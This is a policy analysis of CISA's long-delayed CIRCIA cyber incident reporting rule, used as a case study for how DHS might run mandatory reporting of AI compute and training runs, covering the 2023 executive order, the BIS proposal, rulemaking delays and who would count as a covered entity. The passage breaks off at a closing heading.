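# CISA's cyber incident reporting rule as a model for Homeland Security oversight of AI

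## The reporting law, the agency, and what AI compute reporting would require

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is a United States law that requires operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, water utilities, banks and hospitals, to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Congress left most of the details for CISA to set by regulation. CISA published a draft rule in April 2024 and sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The rule was still pending there on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), so the duty to report has not yet begun.

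Although CIRCIA sets no rules specifically for AI developers, it is relevant to AI policy because some bills and state laws would have homeland security agencies collect reports from AI companies. Under one version, developers and data-center operators would tell DHS what large computing clusters they hold and what large models they are training. CISA has spent more than four years trying to set up a mandatory reporting system, and its record is evidence of how DHS might handle another.

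### What Congress ordered

Before 2022 the government mostly relied on companies to report cyber incidents voluntarily. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 information-sharing law) shields companies from liability when they share data about cyber threats, but it doesn't require anyone to report an incident or a ransom payment. JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data* lists this gap among the reasons for CIRCIA.

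SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributes the move from voluntary to mandatory reporting to concerns that followed two attacks. In 2020 intruders hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds network software and got into federal agencies and large firms that used it. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a fuel pipeline that supplies much of the East Coast, and the company paid the attackers. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had added to these concerns by the time the bill passed, as Infosecurity Magazine's *US Passes "Game-Changing" Cyber Incident Reporting Legislation* (2022) reported. President Biden signed CIRCIA on 15 March 2022 as part of an omnibus spending bill. Its text came from an earlier proposal by Senators Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Rob Portman, a Republican, according to Cleary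 Gottlieb's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act Signed Into Law*.

The U.S. Code requires a covered entity, meaning an organization subject to the rule, to report a covered cyber incident within 72 hours after it "reasonably believes" that the incident has occurred. CISA may not shorten this deadline. If the entity pays a ransom after a ransomware attack, it must report the payment within 24 hours, even if the attack is not a covered cyber incident. After the first report, the entity must send updates when substantial new information becomes available, until it tells CISA that the incident is over and fully resolved. It must also preserve the relevant data.

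The reports are meant to provide early warning. Mondaq's *What CIRCIA Means For The Nation's Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of a water utility whose operator notices a control system connecting to the outside world. The utility doesn't yet know whether the cause is a misconfigured device or the start of an attack, but a prompt report could let CISA warn the next utility. The statute therefore also requires CISA to make the information available within 24 hours of receiving a report to the Sector Risk Management Agencies, the federal departments responsible for each infrastructure sector, and to other appropriate agencies. Once the rule is in force, CISA's director must also brief congressional leaders every month on the number of reports and the trends in them.

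Congress left nearly everything else to CISA. The agency must describe which companies the statute covers, based on how badly a disruption would hurt national security, the economy or public health, how likely an attacker is to target such a company, and how far damage to it would help an attacker disrupt critical infrastructure. The statute sets a minimum for reportable incidents, such as a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in a system, or a disruption of business operations, and lets CISA set the exact threshold above it. CISA must also settle the details of what a report contains, which data companies must keep and how enforcement will work. The 2022 law requires no company to report until the dates set by CISA's final rule.

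### An agency that works by cooperation

Congress created DHS in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, by merging many existing agencies. CISA took its present name and form in 2018. It defends the networks of civilian federal agencies and advises the companies that run most of the country's infrastructure. It can issue Binding Operational Directives that those agencies must follow. It has relied on persuasion with private companies, with few exceptions, sending out warnings, offering free services and asking for information in return.

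Incident reporting still follows that division. According to MeriTalk, federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA, which encourages everyone else to report voluntarily. On 9 November 2026 CISA released a more detailed version of its reporting form, with new questions based on MITRE ATT&CK, a standard vocabulary for attackers' techniques. These questions make it easier to match reports from different victims of the same campaign. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said such reports are valuable because "one organization's detection is another's protection."

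CIRCIA changes that relationship. CISA depends on companies' goodwill for voluntary reports, but under the rule it will have to require reports from those same companies and, if necessary, take enforcement action against them. The statute also leaves intact every other federal agency's power to regulate cybersecurity, so a bank or a power company will answer to CISA as well as to its existing regulators.

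### From statute to rule

A statute like CIRCIA becomes binding on companies in stages. The agency first publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, with the draft text and the reasons for it. Members of the public, mostly affected companies and their trade associations, send comments. The agency considers them and writes a final version. If that version is significant enough, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office, reviews it and circulates it to other agencies before publication. The agency then publishes the final text in the *Federal Register* with an effective date.

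CIRCIA gave CISA 24 months to propose the rule and another 18 to finalize it, and CISA has missed the second deadline by more than a year. When it announced its 2026 town halls, CISA said it might go back and reopen the comment period, according to Covington's *CISA town halls signal key cyber rule changes ahead* (2026). On 1 October it sent the rule to OIRA for review, which Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) describes as the last major step before publication. Covington says the review can take up to 90 days, so it could run until 30 December. Companies can still try to influence the text during the review, which the law firm Wiley's client note *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* presents as a window for last-minute engagement. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts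 that the rule will take effect in early 2027. The final rule's contents are not public, so the statute and the 2024 proposal are the only guides to them.

### What a compute report would tell the government

Compute and training-run reporting is a duty to tell the government about large computing clusters and about large training runs, planned or under way. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data, and its size is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. Policy proposals often set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and treat a company that trains models above it as a frontier developer.

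Clusters have a separate threshold, usually 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size running continuously at its theoretical maximum would reach the training threshold of 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run well below their maximum, so they would need some weeks. A register of clusters would therefore show who could train a reportable model within a month or two, whether or not the owner had announced plans to.

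The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department best known for export controls, gave the fullest official account of what the government wanted to know in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). The government would have learned how many US companies were developing the most capable models, planned to, or had the hardware to do so. BIS would then have asked those companies about the security of the training process, who owned and possessed the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how the weights were guarded. It would also have asked for the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws and dangerous abilities. In both the proposal and its public announcement, BIS justified these questions by the needs of national defense. The military and its suppliers would come to depend on such models, so the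 government had to know whether they were reliable and secure, and whether an adversary or a terrorist group could use them to build weapons.

Under CIRCIA, a company has three days to report an attack that it may not yet understand. An AI developer would report its own plans months ahead, and could calculate whether a training run will cross the reporting threshold. CISA estimated that its 2024 proposal would cover about 316,000 entities, whereas BIS counted between zero and 15 companies above its thresholds. However, a developer's training plans are important commercial secrets, and BIS called the information "extremely sensitive".

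The reports might be inaccurate, and training compute might be a poor thing to measure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the existing compute thresholds came with an independent technical way to check that a company had declared all its runs or counted them correctly. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) accepts that progress will probably still need large training runs, but questions whether they remain the main point of control. BIS had partly addressed this second concern by defining training as any process by which a model learns from data, including the later stages that refine a model after its first and largest round of training. It would not have counted the computing power a company uses to run a finished model. BIS also wanted test results, because the size of a run is only a rough sign of what the model can do.

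### The order of 2023 and the proposal of 2024

The federal government has tried to impose this kind of reporting once. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require two sets of reports (Federal Register, 2023). Companies developing powerful general-purpose models, which the order called dual-use foundation models, had to report on their training, security and test results. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct industry, and demand information from it, for the national defense.

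The order set interim thresholds that applied until Commerce set its own. For models, the threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. For clusters, it was 10^20 operations per second, counting machines in a single data center connected by network links of more than 100 gigabits per second. Link speed matters because thousands of chips can train one model together only if they exchange data quickly. The order also told Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models.

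BIS sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, only 88 days after the order, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. A permanent system required a rule, which BIS proposed on 11 September 2024, allowing a month for comments. The proposal kept the 10^26 threshold for models and left biological models to a separate survey. For clusters, it kept the 10^20 threshold but raised the networking threshold to 300 gigabits per second. It also dropped the condition that the machines be in one data center, so on its face it would have covered clusters spread over several sites.

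The procedure was simple by the standards of federal reporting. Each quarter, a company above either threshold would have emailed BIS a list of the relevant activities it planned for the next six months. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would have covered plans until 15 October. BIS would have replied with detailed questions. The company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer, and seven days to clarify an unclear one. A company that stopped training large models would have had to confirm each quarter, for seven more quarters, that it had nothing to report. BIS estimated that all companies together would spend 5,000 hours a year on reporting. The Defense Production Act would also have kept the information confidential, because it forbids the government to publish such information unless the President finds that withholding it is contrary to the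 national defense.

The scheme never came into force. President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The BIS proposal was then four months old. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the proposal as not finalized in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which is based on a copy from November 2024. No final rule or formal notice of withdrawal has come to light since. The rescission removed the instruction on which BIS was acting but left the Defense Production Act unchanged.

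*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that the order showed compute reporting to be administratively workable. The evidence for that is thin, because BIS ran only one survey, of companies it had picked itself, and the quarterly cycle never started. The survey does show that an agency can question a handful of large companies within three months when a president orders it and a statute already gives it the power to ask. It is still unclear whether BIS could have identified a company that failed to report, or whether it could have kept the reports up to date for years.

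### What the order gave DHS

The same order gave DHS other duties, but receiving compute reports was not among them. Section 4.3 required other government agencies, with CISA coordinating, to send the Secretary of Homeland Security yearly assessments of the risks of using AI in each critical infrastructure sector. The Secretary was to incorporate federal guidance on AI risk into security guidelines for infrastructure operators and to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, an advisory committee of outside experts and officials. DHS was also to run a pilot project that used AI to find and fix weaknesses in civilian government software.

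Section 4.4 required DHS to evaluate whether AI could help someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to send the President a report with recommendations on regulating the training and release of models that could. DHS also had to develop ways to test the screening that companies use to stop customers from ordering dangerous DNA sequences. These tasks only involved assessing risks and giving advice, while Commerce had the power to make AI companies hand over information.

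The current administration has brought CISA closer to AI developers through a voluntary arrangement. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and DHS, acting through CISA, to design a framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The framework covers models based on their cyber capabilities, which the government measures in classified tests, rather than their training compute. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, in consultation with several officials, including CISA's director. This part of the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance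 of AI models. A reporting duty would be neither, but the order does not create one.

DHS thus has no record of its own in compute reporting, and CISA's work on CIRCIA is the closest substitute for judging how it would handle such reports. Some of CISA's difficulties are plainly specific to DHS. CISA has long relied on voluntary cooperation, and a shutdown of DHS disrupted the rule's schedule, as SC Media reports. Any agency that collects mandatory reports would face the other difficulties, because it has to decide who must file and when, align its requirements with those of other regulators, protect the information it receives and deal with companies that do not respond. The BIS proposal is a partial check on which difficulties are specific to DHS, since it gave the same task to a different department. Its numerical thresholds spared BIS much of the argument over who was covered. The proposal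 still had to go through notice and comment, and because no act of Congress required the rule, a change of president was enough to stop it.

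## How the rule was made, and why it took more than four years

CISA took about 54 months from the signing of CIRCIA to send its final rule to OIRA. The statute had allowed 42 months to write and publish it. CISA published the 2024 proposal close to schedule, so nearly all of the delay came after that.

### From the request for information to the proposal

CISA started by consulting the companies it planned to regulate. On 12 September 2022 it published a request for information, a notice that invites comments before an agency drafts a rule, and gave the public 60 days to respond. It also held listening sessions around the country and online for the 16 sectors the government counts as critical infrastructure. CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Rulemaking; Town Hall Meetings* (2026) reports about 130 comments and 730 attendees.

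The statute set a deadline of 15 March 2024 for the proposal (Mondaq, 2026), and CISA published it on 4 April, 20 days late. Companies then had 90 days to comment. CISA received about 300 submissions, a modest number for a federal rule, but they challenged the main parts of the draft, including whom it covered and which incidents counted. An agency has to answer significant objections when it publishes a final rule, or a court can set the rule aside. The deadline for the final rule passed in early October 2025.

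### A year of missed dates

The comment period had been closed for six months when President Trump took office in January 2025. His administration held the rule back to collect more feedback, according to Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026). The new timetable first appeared on 15 August 2025, when OIRA's website briefly showed the administration's first regulatory agenda, a list of the rules that agencies plan to issue. Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025) reported that the agenda scheduled CISA's rule for May 2026. The version released on 4 September kept that date, according to Ashden Fein (2025), a lawyer at Covington. The administration had therefore given up on the statutory deadline at least seven weeks before it passed. CISA attributed the delay to the volume of comments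 and a wish to streamline the requirements, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026).

On 13 February 2026 CISA announced seven virtual town hall meetings, to run from 9 March to 2 April. Mondaq's *DHS Announces Virtual Town Halls on CIRCIA Final Rule* (2026) describes them as the first regulatory action on the rule in nearly two years. DHS's funding ran out on 14 February. The lapse lasted until 30 April, and CISA held none of the meetings, as it explained in the Federal Register notice (2026) that moved them to 15–18 June. The May target passed while companies were waiting for the new dates. On 3 July the administration published another agenda with a September target. CISA missed that too, and sent the rule to OIRA on 1 October.

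There is no public report that OIRA has finished its review. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* notes that the White House has often cleared final rules within a few weeks, but MeriTalk found this one still pending after nearly six. The 90-day review period ends on 30 December, but OIRA can finish earlier or take longer, as Legal 500's *EPA Sends Revised TSCA Risk Evaluation Procedures Rule To OMB For Review* (2026) explains about a chemicals rule. Companies will probably have more time to comply after publication. Frank Balonis of the software company Kiteworks expects them to have several months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026).

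### The town halls as a procedure

CISA did not have to hold the town halls, according to Byte Back's *CISA Announces Rescheduled Virtual Town Hall Meetings for CIRCIA Rulemaking* (2026), and Mondaq's *CISA Announces New CIRCIA Town Halls Focused on Scope and Burden* says they are not a routine part of rulemaking. The usual way to gather more views would have been to reopen the comment period, but CISA declined to do that for the time being. It said meetings would give a wide range of companies access to the agency while keeping a public record.

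CISA asked each speaker to stop after three minutes, and its officials could not reveal their deliberations or promise any particular change. CISA committed to publishing transcripts and the names of everyone who attended. Anyone who wanted it to consider documents had seven days after a meeting to send them. Although the format was restrictive, CISA reopened most of the disputed questions with a list of 14 topics, including whether a company's size should bring it under the rule at all.

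CISA had planned seven two-hour meetings, five for particular sectors and two general. After the funding lapse, it scheduled two sector meetings and two general ones, each four hours long. Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Agency Resurrects Breach Reporting Rule Town Hall Sessions* (2026) calls this a compressed series, although the scheduled time rose from 14 hours to 16. The sector groups became much broader, so dam operators shared a meeting with hospitals, and banks shared one with nuclear plants.

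More than 1,200 people took part, compared with about 730 at the 2022 listening sessions. According to Covington, industry speakers mostly wanted a narrower duty to report, and officials often responded by asking for proposed wording, examples or objective criteria. CyberScoop's *Industry's message on CIRCIA* reported that several industry representatives still did not know how much of the advice CISA would take after it published the transcripts.

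CISA sent the final text to OIRA within 15 weeks of the last meeting, which was quick compared with the previous two years. Perhaps much of the text already existed, or the meetings led to few changes. Nobody outside government can tell until the rule is published.

### Where the time went

| Stage | Dates | Months (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Enactment to proposal | 15 March 2022 to 4 April 2024 | 25 |
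| Public comment | April to early July 2024 | 3 |
| No formal step | July 2024 to 13 February 2026 | 19 |
| Town halls, from announcement to last session | 13 February to 18 June 2026 | 4 |
| Completion of the final text | 18 June to 1 October 2026 | 3 |

CISA blames the delay on "multiple funding lapses", which a spokesperson told CyberScoop had affected its work on the rule. Emil Sayegh, chief executive of the security company CyberSheath, also thinks the shutdowns at the end of 2025 and the beginning of 2026 probably caused it.

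The dates only partly support this explanation. The DHS lapse lasted 76 days, and the last town hall moved by 77 days, from 2 April to 18 June, so the lapse accounts for about eleven weeks of an overrun of roughly a year. The earlier shutdown probably delayed CISA further, but neither can explain the missed deadline of October 2025, because the administration had already moved the date to May 2026 by mid-August. Even the May date was doubtful before the lapse had any effect. In its February account of the planned town halls, Mondaq expected the date to slip because CISA would need time to deal with companies' feedback.

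### Causes particular to DHS

The spring funding lapse affected DHS's own appropriation, so an agency in a department that was still funded could have held the meetings on time. The lapse is therefore the clearest cause of delay specific to DHS, though it was also partly bad luck, since any department can lose its funding in another year.

The effect of CISA's inexperience on the timeline is harder to measure. Federal News Network describes the incident reporting regulations as the first that CISA has developed. They were also unusually difficult to write. Zack Finstad of the technology company Logically told Infosecurity Magazine that other laws of this kind apply to a single sector or to publicly traded companies. A banking regulator already knows the firms and systems that its reporting rule will cover, but CISA had to write one rule for hospitals, pipelines and chemical distributors.

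Still, CISA finished drafting its proposal only 20 days late, and inexperience would probably do the most damage at that stage. Inexperience may have mattered more afterwards, when CISA had to decide which objections to accept. CyberScoop attributes some of the later delay to deep cuts in CISA's staff, which would have slowed that work even for an experienced regulator.

### Causes that any agency would face

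Congress left CISA to decide who must report and which incidents count, which allowed the bill to pass without settling disputes over those questions. The disputes returned during the rulemaking, when affected companies could contest each of CISA's decisions. Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, complained in June 2026 that the draft was not what Congress had intended. His complaint arose partly because the statute gave CISA room to write a broad rule.

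The timetable also made a change of administration likely to interfere. A presidential term lasts 48 months and CIRCIA allowed 42, so only a law signed in the first six months of a term would reach its final deadline before the next inauguration. President Biden signed CIRCIA about 14 months into his term. The new administration inherited a draft that industry had criticized, and had little reason to publish it unchanged. Any department would have been in the same position. The Commerce Department's proposal for AI companies also stalled after the same inauguration, although BIS had produced it in less than 11 months.

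Missing the deadline had no automatic consequence. The statute included no simpler rule that would take effect if CISA was late, and companies did not have to file reports in the meantime. In June 2026, eight months after the deadline, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said he had no particular date in mind for the final rule.

Congress did not apply consistent pressure. The House Appropriations Committee urged CISA to finish promptly and asked for updates in its quarterly briefings, while Garbarino said he was glad the administration had delayed the rule. A court can order an agency to act after an unreasonable delay, but only if someone sues. The companies tracking the rule most closely had little reason to sue, because the rule would require them to report incidents.

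### The case for taking longer

Garbarino argues that a bad rule would have been worse than a late one. Companies already faced many reporting requirements, and he said Congress had wanted CIRCIA to be "the one, not just another one." A narrow rule might also work better, because CISA would receive fewer trivial reports and companies could spend the first days of an attack responding to it.

Some signs suggest that the extra time will produce such a rule. One industry representative told CyberScoop that CISA seemed likely to start with a simpler rule and expand it later. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (29 September 2026) quoted National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements. But Covington notes that CISA did not commit to narrowing either main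 definition, and expects the requirements to stay broadly the same.

The defense justifies the decision to revise the draft better than it justifies the length of the delay. CISA already knew the main objections from the 2024 comments, and speakers at the June 2026 town halls repeated many of them. The town halls may have given CISA better wording, but it could have asked for that a year earlier. Meanwhile, the government went without the mandatory reports meant to provide early warning of attacks. The attacks were changing too. An industry representative told CyberScoop that Congress passed the law before ChatGPT existed, and that AI has since changed how quickly defenders can find and deal with threats.

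### What the same delay would mean for AI reporting

If Congress passed an AI reporting statute in January 2027 and the responsible agency took as long as CISA did, the final rule would reach OIRA about 54 months later, in mid-2031. The first reports would come later still, after review, publication and a compliance period.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At the lower rate it would grow about 512-fold in 54 months (4 to the power of 4.5), and at the higher rate about 1,400-fold. These figures assume a constant rate and are not a forecast, because shortages of chips, electricity or money could slow the growth. If computing power only doubled each year, it would be about 23 times greater after 54 months.

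With growth on this scale, a fixed threshold could cover more developers over time. If Congress set it at the size of the largest training run of January 2027, it would at first cover only the leading developers. By mid-2031, at fourfold annual growth, a developer could cross it with about one five-hundredth of the computing power used in the largest runs. The agency might spend years consulting a handful of companies and then find that its rule applied to many others that had never commented.

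Even if the agency kept to CIRCIA's 42-month timetable, it would not publish the final rule until July 2030, by which time computing power, growing fourfold a year, would have increased 128-fold. The proposed rule would be due in January 2029, the month a new president takes office. Much of the delay therefore comes from the timetable Congress chose, and CISA added to it by missing its deadlines.

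An AI rule would probably take less time than the 54 months CISA's rule took, since an agency could write a rule for a few large developers faster than one for 316,000 organizations. The difference would be smaller if Congress again left the agency to decide who is covered.

### Duties that do not wait for a final rule

Congress could put AI requirements into force without waiting for a final rule by writing a statutory duty that binds companies directly, or by letting the agency issue a binding rule before it takes comments.

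A direct duty, often called self-executing, would take effect on a date set in the statute. Congress might require any company planning a training run above a stated threshold to notify DHS 30 days beforehand, and the statute would list the few facts the notice must contain. CIRCIA came fairly close to this for ransom payments. It specified the event and the 24-hour deadline but left CISA to define which companies were covered, so the duty had to wait for CISA's rule, as did the law's other reporting duties. Compute reporting could avoid that problem because a numerical threshold can identify who must report.

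The drawback is that Congress would have to get the details right in advance. For example, it would need to define a single training run, and companies might interpret an unclear definition differently until the agency issued guidance or a court ruled. Changing an outdated threshold would require another act of Congress, unless the statute let the agency adjust it by rule. If the agency had that power but was late to use it, companies would still have to report under the old threshold.

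The second option is an interim final rule, which an agency can put into force before considering public comments and revise afterwards. BIS issued its October 2022 export controls on advanced chips this way. Federal law normally requires an agency to take comments first, with an exception for good cause. Courts interpret that exception narrowly, so a company could challenge an agency that used it merely to save time. Congress could reduce this risk by authorizing an interim rule in the statute.

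An interim rule would let specialists write the definitions and correct them after seeing the first reports. It would have been harsh on the hundreds of thousands of organizations covered by the 2024 proposal, because many of them would have had to build reporting procedures before they could object. A small group of AI developers could raise problems with the agency directly, and could change simple notices with little effort.

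However, an interim rule binds nobody until the agency issues it. OIRA can review it if it is significant, and a new administration can hold it back as easily as one did with CISA's rule. A self-executing duty therefore protects better against delays like CIRCIA's. Congress could impose such a duty for a short initial notice and authorize an interim rule for the more detailed questions. A new administration might still not enforce the notice requirement, but companies would be legally bound by it until Congress changed the law.

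## Who must report

Under CIRCIA, a covered entity must belong to a critical infrastructure sector and fit a description that CISA adopts by rule. Congress referred to Presidential Policy Directive 21, issued in 2013, for the list of 16 sectors, which include chemicals, dams, information technology and water. The directive does not set boundaries for any sector, so CISA had to determine them before deciding which organizations should report.

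### How CISA read the statute

CISA took each sector's boundaries from a plan that government and industry had written together, according to its 2024 proposal, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements*. The plans define the sectors very broadly. The food and agriculture plan includes more than 935,000 restaurants and other food service businesses and about 2.1 million farms, and the commercial facilities plan includes a million office buildings. The United States has roughly 35 million organizations with legal standing, including businesses without employees, and CISA concluded that the vast majority belonged to some sector. The exceptions it gave include law firms, advertising firms, political parties and think tanks.

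To choose among these organizations, CISA had to weigh the statute's three factors: the harm a disruption would cause, the likelihood of an attack, and how much an attack would help someone disrupt critical infrastructure. CISA matched them to the three parts of a common formula for risk, which multiplies consequence, threat and vulnerability. It decided that it had to consider all three factors when writing the description, but that a covered entity need not meet each one. For example, a company might hold intellectual property whose theft would damage national security, even if the theft would not help anyone disrupt infrastructure. A frontier developer fits this example because a foreign government might want to steal its model weights.

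### The size route and the sector route

Under the proposal, an organization in one of the 16 sectors would have to report if it was large enough or met a criterion written for a particular sector.

The size route covers any organization that exceeds the Small Business Administration's (SBA) limit for a small business in its industry. The SBA has separate limits for more than 1,000 industries. Some are based on the number of employees, from 100 to 1,500, and others on annual revenue, from $2.25 million to $47 million. The law firm Venable (2024) gives the examples of physicians' offices with more than $16 million in revenue and software publishers with more than $47 million.

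The sector route generally depends on what a business does or whom it serves, regardless of its size. It covers hospitals with at least 100 beds, water systems that serve more than 3,300 people, local governments with at least 50,000 residents, internet providers, broadcasters, and makers of moderate- or high-risk medical devices. CISA wrote no criteria for commercial facilities, dams, or food and agriculture, expecting the size route or another sector's criteria to cover the important organizations in those sectors.

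Either route covers the whole organization. If a company owns 20 chemical distribution sites and only five fall under federal chemical security rules, it must report a serious incident at any of the 20. CISA argued that companies would otherwise lose time working out which site an attack had affected.

CISA estimated that 316,244 organizations would be covered entities, according to CRN's *CISA*, a trade press article on the proposal. That is slightly under 1 percent of the 35 million. CISA classed 310,855 of the covered entities, or 98 percent, as small entities, even though the rule's size test is meant to spare small businesses. An organization over the SBA limit is not a small business, so most of the total must come from the sector route.

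Changing one sector criterion can therefore change the total considerably. CISA considered covering all 150,000-plus public water systems and sewage treatment works in the country, instead of roughly the largest fifth. Water and wastewater operators would then have made up nearly 40 percent of all covered entities. CISA rejected the idea, partly because many of the smallest systems, such as a hand-pumped well at a campground, have no computers to attack.

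### The dispute over breadth

Before CISA proposed its rule, companies and trade groups disagreed about how a company's size should affect whether it must report. In response to CISA's 2022 request for information, the Information Technology-ISAC, through which technology companies share threat data, suggested judging a company by how critical its products are to infrastructure. (ISC)2, an association of security professionals, wanted CISA to consider a company's services and their effect on customers instead of its revenue and number of employees. NCTA, which represents cable companies, asked for criteria that ignored both size and sector, because online services of all kinds depend on one another.

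Other commenters favored a size test that would have covered more companies than the one CISA chose. The Computing Technology Industry Association, the Cyber Threat Alliance and SolarWinds, whose software the 2020 intruders had used, recommended including every organization with 50 or more employees. The National Retail Federation, the National Rural Electric Cooperative Association and the hospital group UnityPoint Health suggested using a much shorter list, which DHS keeps under a 2013 executive order. It identifies infrastructure where a cyberattack could have catastrophic regional or national effects. CISA declined to use it because companies might stop cooperating if being listed brought legal duties, and because yearly updates would leave them unsure whether they were covered.

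After the proposal came out, members of Congress raised the same problem at a hearing on 1 May 2024, recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Surveying CIRCIA* (2025). Representative Eric Swalwell, the senior Democrat on the cybersecurity subcommittee, warned against burdening small and medium-sized businesses that would only send CISA "worthless data." He said Automated Indicator Sharing, an earlier program for exchanging threat data, had fallen short partly because it favored quantity over quality.

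Scott Aaronson of the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned power companies, was more concerned about the range of incidents. One of the institute's larger members expected to file at least 600 reports a month, or about 65,000 through 2033. CISA had predicted 210,525 reports from all covered entities over the same period.

At the June 2026 town halls, many speakers called for CISA to drop the size-based criterion. CISA did not commit to doing so, but Covington takes the agency's requests for more precise sector criteria as a sign that it may be considering targeted technical changes.

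Dropping the size route would probably achieve less than these speakers hoped. CISA had examined the idea in 2024 and concluded that it would need new sector criteria to keep large food companies, retailers, health insurers and others under the rule, so the total would fall only slightly. The change also would not help the small businesses Swalwell was worried about, because they are covered through the sector route and CISA could exclude them only by raising thresholds there.

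CISA gave several reasons for applying the rule broadly. It needs reports from many victims to recognize a new method of attack and warn others, and an attack on an unimportant company can reveal a method that attackers will later use against a power plant. Congress had also limited which incidents CISA could ask about, and CISA feared that if it also defined "covered entity" narrowly, it would receive too few reports. It estimated that it would receive only about two reports for every three covered entities through 2033.

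For large companies, CISA relied on figures from Verizon's annual study of data breaches. In the 2023 edition, organizations with more than 1,000 employees suffered 41 percent of the incidents for which Verizon knew the victim's size, although they make up about 0.1 percent of American employers. They are also better able to file a report while still dealing with an attack.

If Aaronson's estimate is right, a few large companies could supply all the reports CISA can read, which weakens the argument about numbers. But thousands of reports from one power company would reveal little about attacks on hospitals or water utilities, so CISA has a stronger case for covering every sector than for covering so many organizations in each one.

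### A frontier developer under the proposed test

A frontier developer that sells access to its models, including to federal agencies, would almost certainly belong to the information technology sector, which CISA describes as hundreds of thousands of companies of all sizes. If the SBA's category for software publishers applied, the developer would meet the size test once its revenue passed $47 million. It would also qualify under the sector route, because one of the four information technology criteria covers anyone who knowingly provides hardware, software, systems or services to the federal government, directly or through a reseller. That criterion would apply for as long as the developer sold or supported the product.

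The result is less certain for a young laboratory that spends hundreds of millions of dollars of investors' money on training and sells almost nothing. The SBA test for software publishers measures revenue, so the laboratory could count as a small business. It might also classify itself as a research company, in which case the SBA would count its employees instead. Without federal customers, it would have to meet one of the other three information technology criteria to be covered. Two of them concern the internet's domain name system and industrial control equipment, which a model developer would not normally supply.

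The remaining criterion covers "critical software," a term that the National Institute of Standards and Technology defined in 2021. The definition includes software with direct or privileged access to computing or networking resources, and software designed to control access to data. It predates AI agents that run commands on a customer's computers, but it might cover them. It would probably not cover a model that only returns text to a user. The criterion applies only to companies that sell, license or maintain the software, so it would not cover a laboratory that kept its model for internal use.

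It is also unclear whether developers that publish their model weights for anyone to download would have to report. The federal supplier criterion depends on what the developer knows, and a federal agency could use the model without the developer's knowledge. CISA asked for comments on how open-source projects could find out whether the government was using their work.

The proposal could thus miss a company that is training a very large model but has released nothing yet, the kind of company a compute reporting rule would most need to cover. A developer that did qualify would have to report cyberattacks and ransom payments to CISA, but not its training runs.

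### A data-center operator under the proposed test

None of the information technology criteria is specific to data centers or cloud companies. CISA considered a criterion for cloud providers that use open-source software but left it out and asked for comments on whether to add one. A large cloud company would still qualify because it would exceed even the highest SBA limits. It would also meet the federal supplier criterion if it served a government agency.

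A harder case is a company that owns a building with power and cooling and leases it to a single AI developer, which installs its own chips. The company might belong to the information technology sector because of what the building houses, or to the commercial facilities sector, which includes real estate. It sells no software and has no federal customers, so it would probably have to report only if it exceeded the SBA limit for its industry, and that limit depends on how the company classifies its business. If it also ran a power plant, it could have to report under a separate criterion for companies that must file incident reports with the Department of Energy or under the electricity industry's security standards.

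Covington notes that the final rule may also leave open whether CIRCIA applies to foreign companies or to infrastructure outside the United States, where American developers can rent computing power.

The size criterion matters more for AI companies than for most covered entities. If CISA removed it without adding one for AI or data centers, the rule would probably no longer cover the landlord or a developer with high revenue but no federal customers or critical software.

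### What a compute threshold would settle

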